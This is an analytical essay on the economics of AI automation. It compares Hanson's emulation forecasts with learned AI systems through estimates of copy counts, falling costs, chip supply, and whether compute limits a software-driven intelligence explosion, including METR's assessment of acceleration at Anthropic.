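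Erdil and Besiroglu think the ceiling is probably high, because estimates for the United States put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But how easily capital replaces labour overall is only a rough guide to how easily one task can substitute for another. They also warn against assuming unlimited machine labour. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

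The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that these limits were weakening. As Trammell and Korinek describe his tests, if capital were becoming a good substitute for labour, growth should be rising and capital owners should be getting a larger share of income. If computer-made products were a good substitute for other things, consumers should be spending a rising share of their income on them as their prices fell. Nordhaus concluded that, on balance, the evidence up to 2020 supported neither idea.

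His tests are useful for detecting a gradual change, but they would miss the transition in Hanson's simplest model, where growth and income shares would show no sign of it until machine workers became cheap enough to build.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has made the fullest recent case for slow growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

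Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. A summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation. Hanson's equation relies on the same effect. He differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly on how much the tasks still done by people hold back the rest of the economy.

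Their forecasts vary widely. The March 2026 essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* cites a result from the paper in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

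The weak-links argument is strong as long as important tasks still need people, which could be a long time if AI learns jobs a few at a time. It would matter much less for emulations, because an emulation of a capable person could do all of that person's mental work from the start. Once machines can do every task cheaply, human labour no longer limits growth.

### Hanson's forecast after ChatGPT

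Hanson has kept the main parts of his forecast. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster. He thought the most likely cause was AI coming to dominate the economy, perhaps as emulations or in more alien forms.

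This forecast is vaguer than the one in *The Age of Em*, and it no longer depends on emulations coming first. But it still relies on past jumps in growth, so the rise of language models does little to strengthen or weaken Hanson's case for such short doubling times.

Hanson also expected growth to change slowly most of the time, because a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the world economy. This is close to the view Yudkowsky had attributed to him ten years earlier. A decade would give people far more time to react than Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion would. But the economy would end up growing much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where it takes nearly six years to double in 2040.

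## How learned AI systems differ from emulations in cost, copying and ability

Hanson's argument about wages depends on cheap copying, and learned AI systems are as easy to copy as emulations. A trained system is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusted during training. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can start another copy, which has all the skills of the original without further training.

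In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson imagined firms training a few machines intensely and copying the best trainees, which is roughly what AI developers now do. He also presumed that strong security would prevent bootleg copies, but some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Any firm with chips can sell an open model's work, so the price of that work should fall towards the cost of running the model, much as the pay of Hanson's copied lawyers does.

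Running a learned AI system takes far less computation than running an emulation. In an estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 performs 100 billion to 600 billion operations for each token it writes. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word.) People think at around 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. At that speed GPT-5 needs one to five trillion operations a second, at least 200 times fewer than the 10^15 that Binder assumes for a brain. The roadmap's figure for a model of single neurons firing, 10^18, is at least 200,000 times higher than GPT-5's. GPT-5 often uses many more tokens than a person would for the same job, but even with thirty times as many it would stay below Binder's figure. Sotala had expected AI to have some advantage of this kind over emulations, because it doesn't have to work the way the brain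 does.

### How many copies the training computer can run

An emulation gets its skills from a brain scan, so its builders only need a computer large enough to run it. Training a learned system takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so its developer needs a much larger computer.

Two rules of thumb show how much more. Let N be the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which is roughly twice as much work as running the model. If training uses D tokens of text and lasts T seconds, the computer must perform 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that produces v tokens a second needs 2Nv. Dividing one by the other gives:

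copies = 3D / (T × v)

The parameter count N cancels out because a model with twice as many parameters needs a computer twice as large to train in the same time, but each copy also needs twice as much computing power to run.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, and each copy produces ten tokens a second, slightly faster than human thought. The training computer can then run about 1.04 million copies. Running day and night, they work as many hours as 4.4 million people with 40-hour weeks.

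This greatly loosens the hardware limit at the start. An emulation project can run many copies on its first day only if computers became cheap while it waited for something else, such as the cell models. A developer of learned AI already has enough hardware to run many copies, because it needed that hardware to train the first one. After that, the developer can run more copies only by getting more chips or reducing the computing each copy needs.

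### Memory, long reasoning and reinforcement learning

Chips do less useful arithmetic when running a model than when training it, but the formula assumes they do the same amount. During training, a chip can process many tokens of existing text at once. A model that is writing produces tokens one at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. If chips reach 40 per cent in training, which is fairly typical of large runs, the estimate falls from a million copies to between 130,000 and 780,000. Long documents make the problem worse because each copy needs memory for its own record of the text.

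This limit would constrain emulations more. Copies of a model can share one set of parameters in memory, because the parameters don't change while the copies work. Emulations of one person would each form new memories, so their synapses would gradually diverge and each would need its own storage.

Long reasoning reduces the number further, because current models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 278 tokens per second of human work. With these values for v, the training computer can do the work of 37,500 to 375,000 people at once. If its chips also run at only 5 per cent of peak speed, the lower figure drops to about 5,000.

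Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, has two opposite effects on how many copies a developer can run. It adds computation that the 6ND rule for text leaves out. If it takes as much computing power as training on text did, a developer who still wants to finish in 100 days needs a computer twice as large, which can run twice as many copies. But it also teaches models to reason at length, which raises v. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Ord regards this as a lasting burden, because a developer pays for training once while users pay for long reasoning every time. Epoch AI answered that the cost of running models keeps falling.

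The count can also be well above a million. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A computer that could do this in 100 days could run 10 million to 58 million copies of a model the size of GPT-5 at ten tokens a second, ignoring memory and long reasoning. A million is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for copies at human thinking speed, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and the number of people those copies could replace is even less certain.

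### Estimates of the AI workforce

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computing capacity could match, based on the tokens its chips produce. OpenAI was using chips with the combined speed of about 480,000 NVIDIA H100s to run models rather than train them. From the chips' speed and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, Epoch AI estimated that they produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. On the METR tasks, however, GPT-5 uses 0.8 million to 8 million tokens to do a day's work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

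Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 operations a second, as Binder and others do, gives only about 100,000 workers. (The post calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only about 70 times.) The brain is therefore a poor guide to how many learned systems a given stock of chips can run.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on mostly future hardware. It uses expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that currently limits chip production, to calculate how many NVIDIA GB300 chips could be made from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes a single company running a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing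 power.

| Estimate | Hardware | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, most capable models | AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | 8 billion |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power at the end of 2027 | 50 million |

The rows measure slightly different things. Li and Bye count working hours, while AI 2027 counts thinking speed and assumes the copies are superintelligent. None of the rows shows how many jobs AI could take over. Epoch AI points out that its figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks AI can already do, and that 7 million would be too few to cause explosive growth even if they could do everything. The objection about numbers would not apply to eight billion workers, which is more than twice the number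 of people who work.

Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to justify the investment or whether the new chips will produce a glut of agents. If a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers are on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand doesn't catch up, prices will fall towards the cost of chips and power.

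### What the same score costs a year later

The cost of learned AI falls faster than the cost of its hardware, because developers also find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model or fewer tokens.

To measure the combined effect, Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way, at different dates over three years, to reach a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. One test, GPQA Diamond, has doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a newly released OpenAI reasoning model could answer 75 per cent of them correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

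That is an extreme case. Across all five tests, the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The AI chip performance that a dollar buys rises by about 49 per cent a year, which accounts for only about a sixth of the decline on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes from better software, better use of the chips and thinner profit margins.

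The price of a given score falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. This slowdown is a good reason not to use 13-fold a year as the permanent rate of price decline in Hanson's growth formula, which requires a steady rate.

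Falling prices may also overstate how much costs have fallen. Nils Lehr, commenting on the study, asked how much of the price drop came from investors covering the developers' losses. Another reader expected the cost of completed, checked work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a test answer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides evidence for that second doubt. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used test scores to compare models of equal quality. In the September version of the paper, the price per token at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. A November revision lowered the figure to 0.51. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. The result is sensitive to the choice of tests, since leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training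 data changes the September figure by 0.49 log points.

The studies probably disagree partly because they track different prices. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including old models that providers still sell at old prices. The price will fall by something closer to 13-fold for a firm that switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months, but it may not fall for one that always buys the best model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold.

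Better software makes hardware much less of a limit on work that AI already does well, but longer reasoning and larger models have been making it more of a limit on work that only the newest models can do.

### Hanson's landscape of tasks

Hanson's article compares all jobs to a landscape, in which the ground is higher where people have a greater advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines do the jobs that are under water, and the water rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

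As in Hanson's second growth model, automating some jobs can raise pay in others. In the 1920s, mass-produced cars reduced the incomes of saddle makers and stable hands but raised those of car designers and machinists. Hanson thought this pattern could stop if a small further improvement in machines made them competitive at a vast number of jobs at once. He expected this to happen if the cheapest smart machines were emulations. An emulated person is about as good as a real one at nearly every mental task, so the same fall in hardware prices would make emulations competitive at nearly all of them.

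Learned AI seems to have much more uneven abilities than emulations would. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. Few people could do that at any price. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own office in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

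GPT-5's token use relative to a person's also varies by task. It translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use to think about it, but it uses 3 to 33 times as many as a person on METR's software tasks. Even so, GPT-5 does that work for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100.

Cheaper hardware helps machines replace people only in tasks that machines can already do at some price. Current AI can't do many tasks however much computing power it uses, and those tasks will stay out of reach until somebody trains a better model. This uneven ability makes extra copies of a model less valuable, though a computer can still run just as many. The tasks still left to people then limit growth in the whole economy more than hardware does, as in Jones's argument about weak links.

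It is hard to judge how long automation by learned AI will stay gradual. Epoch AI's trial covers one small research organisation, and a new version of a general model can improve at many tasks at once, so the range of tasks AI can do may grow in jumps. Automating many jobs may also depend on the same few abilities, such as working reliably for weeks without supervision. If so, AI could take over a large share of jobs soon after developers supply those abilities, and the chips to run hundreds of millions of agents might already be in place. Learned AI would then automate the economy more gradually than emulations at first, but perhaps just as suddenly at the end.

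Physical work is likely to take longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical side of scientific research will have advanced less by 2030 than anything digital. An emulation without a good robot body would also have difficulty with physical work.

### Better versions as well as more copies

Hanson's early emulations differ only in speed, number and the person scanned. Developers of learned AI replace their best model every few months. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without long reasoning, Epoch AI puts the rise at 6 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the trend.

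A new version of a learned AI system can do work that no number of old copies could. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel adds much to what AI can do. If he is right, this limit would constrain an economy of unchanging emulations more than one with learned AI, because the emulations' owners could respond to a hard problem only by running more copies, running them faster or scanning another person.

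A developer can also train the next version of a learned system on what millions of copies learned at work. In Hanson's early period, nobody can merge two emulations, so one copy would have to teach the others as people do.

But training each new version uses computing power that could have run the old one. With the formula's numbers, a training run takes as much computing power as 285,000 years of work by one copy. If the developer then uses the same computer for a year, the new version has to be about 27 per cent more productive than the old one to make up for the 100 days of work lost to training. Recent versions have probably improved by well over that amount on difficult tasks, though this is less clear for simple ones.

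Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the total stock of AI chips. The largest training runs can't take a growing share of that stock forever, but they still have plenty of room to grow. Training Grok 4 would have taken 100 days on less than 1 per cent of the AI chips that existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

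New versions tighten the hardware limit at first, because they are expensive to train and often to run. Over a few years they loosen it, because each chip can do more valuable work.

### How fast the stock of AI chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, to around 20 million H100-equivalents. If all of it ran models as efficiently as OpenAI's chips did, it could do the work of about 290 million people on tasks within GPT-5's abilities.

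Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the combined speed of 2 million H100s. That was double the previous quarter's total and equal to a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025.

The new chips can do more for AI agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares hardware by its memory and the links between chips as well as its arithmetic, and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. So chipmakers have been easing the memory limit on how many copies each computer can run. Even so, Epoch AI found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce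 them.

The number of workers of a given ability that the world can run depends on the supply of chips and on how much computing power each worker needs. The table combines the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity with the estimated price declines. It removes the part of each decline that comes from cheaper chips, at 49 per cent a year, and the rest is assumed to reflect less computation per job.

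| Yearly fall in the price of the same work | Yearly growth in the number of workers |
|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 23-fold |
| 5- to 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 9- to 17-fold |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, per token, September version) | 3.6-fold |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | 1.7-fold |
| Unchanging emulation, for comparison | 2.6-fold |

The top row is probably too high because part of the price decline comes from thinner margins rather than less computation. In the bottom row for learned AI, each job uses more computing power every year, so the workforce grows more slowly than the stock of chips. Hardware sets most of the pace if Zhu's figures are more accurate for real work, but much less of it if Roodman and Bye's are.

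## Whether computing power limits AI research done by AI

Developers already use learned AI systems to help build the next ones, so AI research could speed itself up in the way Shulman described for emulations. In his 2008 equation, researchers were the only input. Research on learned AI also needs experiments, which take a lot of computing power.

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to run experiments to find out whether it works. They train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and then repeat the test on larger models, because some improvements only work at certain sizes. A company that wants AI to do its research therefore needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips to run their experiments.

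AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose a company runs AI researchers on 10,000 chips and experiments on 100,000. If it moves half of the experiment chips to the researchers, it has six times as many researchers and half as many experiments. The researchers could choose their ideas more carefully, test them on smaller models and stop failing experiments early. Whether research speeds up depends on how much these methods make up for running fewer experiments.

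### A thousand times as many researchers

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula built around the elasticity of substitution, σ:

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is the pace of software progress, E is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour by people and AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight a measures how much experiments matter now compared with labour. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^a × L^(1−a).

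The table shows how many times faster software would improve if only research labour grew. Experiments and labour start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

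If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps the pace of research, much as the tasks left to people can cap output in the wider economy. But the rows differ much less for a tenfold increase in labour than for a thousandfold one, so a company whose researchers had become ten times as productive would still know little about the effect of a thousandfold increase.

In the example of the moved chips, if AI does all the research, progress becomes 73 per cent faster with an elasticity of 1, 26 per cent faster with 0.7, and 8 per cent slower with 0.5.

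The ceiling also depends on the weight given to experiments. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, experiments have a weight of about 0.59, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 falls from 5 to 3.4. If their weight were only 0.2, the ceiling would be 43.

### How research could speed itself up

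Whether progress keeps accelerating after a one-off jump in the pace of research depends, as it did for emulations, on the returns to research. Forethought's 2025 work measures these returns as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. This corresponds to λ × p in the extended version of Shulman's equation. Forethought's central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the central estimate, doubling the effort would make software about 2.3 times as efficient, but given the range, the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 12.

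Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, so the elasticity makes no difference, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If the pace of progress is proportional to effort, each doubling of efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the last when r is 1.2, and 19 per cent more when r is 0.8.

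If better software doesn't allow more useful experiments, the feedback loop is much weaker. When the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 1 and the two have equal weights, 1 per cent more labour speeds up research by only half a per cent. The return when labour and experiments grow together, r, then has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. With an elasticity below 1, each further 1 per cent of labour speeds up research by less as the number of researchers grows. At an elasticity of 0.7, even if r is 3, progress accelerates only until software is about five times as efficient, then slows.

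Researchers at Epoch AI have made this case for a compute limit. In a passage that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes, they cite Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they argue, a software-driven takeoff would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, wasn't sure how they had reached the tenfold figure. The calculation above gives a similar limit, assuming fairly generous returns to research.

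Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the general condition for runaway progress in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* With a fixed supply of experiments and an elasticity below 1, each further percentage improvement must get easier to find as software gets better. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could eventually set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

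An elasticity above 1 has the opposite effect. With an elasticity of 2.58 and r at 1.2, progress slows until research labour has grown about 14-fold and then accelerates, even though the company never runs more experiments.

### Do experiments get cheaper too?

Davidson's best reply to Epoch AI is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If a new training method halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Research labor and experiments can then both grow on the same chips, which removes Epoch AI's ceiling on progress. Davidson and Daniel Eth had already argued in Forethought's main paper that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could continue to do so.

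But researchers may need tests on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to release. Suppose such a test uses 1 per cent of the computing in the company's largest training run. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company will probably train a more capable model on the same chips. A test at 1 per cent of that run's size still takes as many chips as before, so the company can't run more of these "near-frontier" experiments.

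Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. First, researchers might learn to predict the behaviour of large models from smaller and smaller tests. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck.

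That is good evidence against a strict limit but not against a looser one, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and may have made up for the shortage. The growth in training runs may also have produced some of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested many of the improvements on small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute.

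Some of the apparent gains from better ideas depended on companies having more hardware each year to use them on. If training runs stopped growing, software might improve much more slowly than the historical record suggests. But the gains also required better ideas such as the transformer, and a million AI researchers might find another design that works better on the chips companies already own.

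A proven idea doesn't give anyone a better model until a company trains one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats training compute as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside the compute for experiments and the compute that runs the AI researchers. Even very fast AI researchers could wait months for a training run to finish.

### Why manufacturing may be a poor guide

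The figure of 0.7 comes from factories, and Davidson has several reasons to expect a higher one in AI research. Studies of the wider economy usually compare places or years in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. He calls applying their results to a thousandfold change "truly heroic" extrapolation. The elasticity also tends to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit what they have plenty of. Fast AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

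Those studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not more capable ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but ability probably matters more in choosing experiments than in running a washing-machine factory, where there is nothing like testing an idea on a small model.

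Economists' estimates imply that unlimited numbers of the best possible researchers would speed up software progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. Davidson's main objection is that these limits seem too low. He finds a limit below 10 times implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because such researchers could improve every part of the system at once, run smaller tests and stop bad ones early. He settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

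This is an informed guess, based on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers. Someone who thinks most good ideas fail for unforeseeable reasons can reasonably accept a ceiling of 5 or 10.

Davidson also says that the exact elasticity within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with 1,000 times the labour, the formula already gives research that is 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other. Even a tenfold speedup would be dramatic, though, so he is right that a compute limit in this range wouldn't prevent a very fast start.

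Forethought puts the chance of a software-driven takeoff, which it defines as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A tenfold rise would fall far short of this threshold but could still be too fast for most plans that assume AI progress keeps pace with chip production.

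### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should buy more of it per employee, and the size of the response gives the elasticity:

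ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years the paper lists add up to only 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, and wages come from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job adverts. The price of compute is the rental price of the kind of chip each company was probably using.

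This version gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee. At that elasticity, researchers and computers could replace each other easily, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a software feedback loop.

The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It divides research compute by the compute used for training, so an experiment takes more compute as the company's models grow. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

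The answers differ because the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose because training runs grew so quickly. Companies bought so much more compute that it took a growing share of their spending, as happens when compute can easily replace labor. They also spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

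Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data can't show how companies responded to having more or fewer. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model fits 98 per cent of the variation.

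The high estimate isn't secure either. Adding training compute to the equation changed it completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, though the margin of error includes 1. With 1,000 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.89 makes research 16 times as fast, compared with 330 times at 2.58.

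*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI that researchers would also need to measure. Each chip can do more research, and fewer research tasks are left that only people can do. If other work can't easily replace those remaining tasks, they can slow research just as Jones's weak links slow the economy. But the model leaves out experiment compute, which its author names as a possible bottleneck, so it can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is more accurate.

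### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

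The main measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that this explanation no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included.

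METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80 per cent, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for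 giving AI most of the credit are also missing. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

METR took no payment and saw far more than any outsider had before, so its conclusion deserves a good deal of weight. But the parts that Anthropic removed include the evidence on bottlenecks, which readers need to judge whether compute limits AI research.

### More compute or better research?

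METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If that is right, the acceleration came from software, which must have started improving more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on its software, meaning how well the developer's methods use that compute. If both had contributed equally to past progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software had contributed two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

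Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must work for software to improve two to three times as fast. She assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and experiments, and that the two are equally important. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to her estimate.

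The agreement doesn't show that the elasticity is 1, because the staff's figure fits an elasticity of 0.7 just as well. At 0.7, making software improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 12 times the labour, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. At today's level of automation, an economy of AI researchers heading for a ceiling would look much like one without a ceiling.

Cotra compares the tenfold labour in this calculation to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A company that instead hired ten times as many researchers would gain much less, because of the diminishing returns that Hanson described.

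The calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its earlier rate, but Anthropic may have increased it faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Multiplying this share by METR's 80 per cent attributes only 44 per cent of the total acceleration to AI.

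Researchers would then also need much less help from AI than Cotra thinks. In Tadepalli's model, if experiment compute stays fixed, labour must grow five- to sevenfold for software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but only 2.5- to threefold if compute grows at the same rate as labour.

He argues from what Anthropic had reason to do and has no figures for what it did. Chips are scarce, and diverting them from paying customers or from training costs money. The staff's own estimate is also evidence against him. If labour and experiment compute had both grown twelvefold beyond their old trends, software should have improved about twelve times as fast, which is far more than METR found. However, the staff may well have exaggerated, and new ideas becoming harder to find would explain part of the gap.

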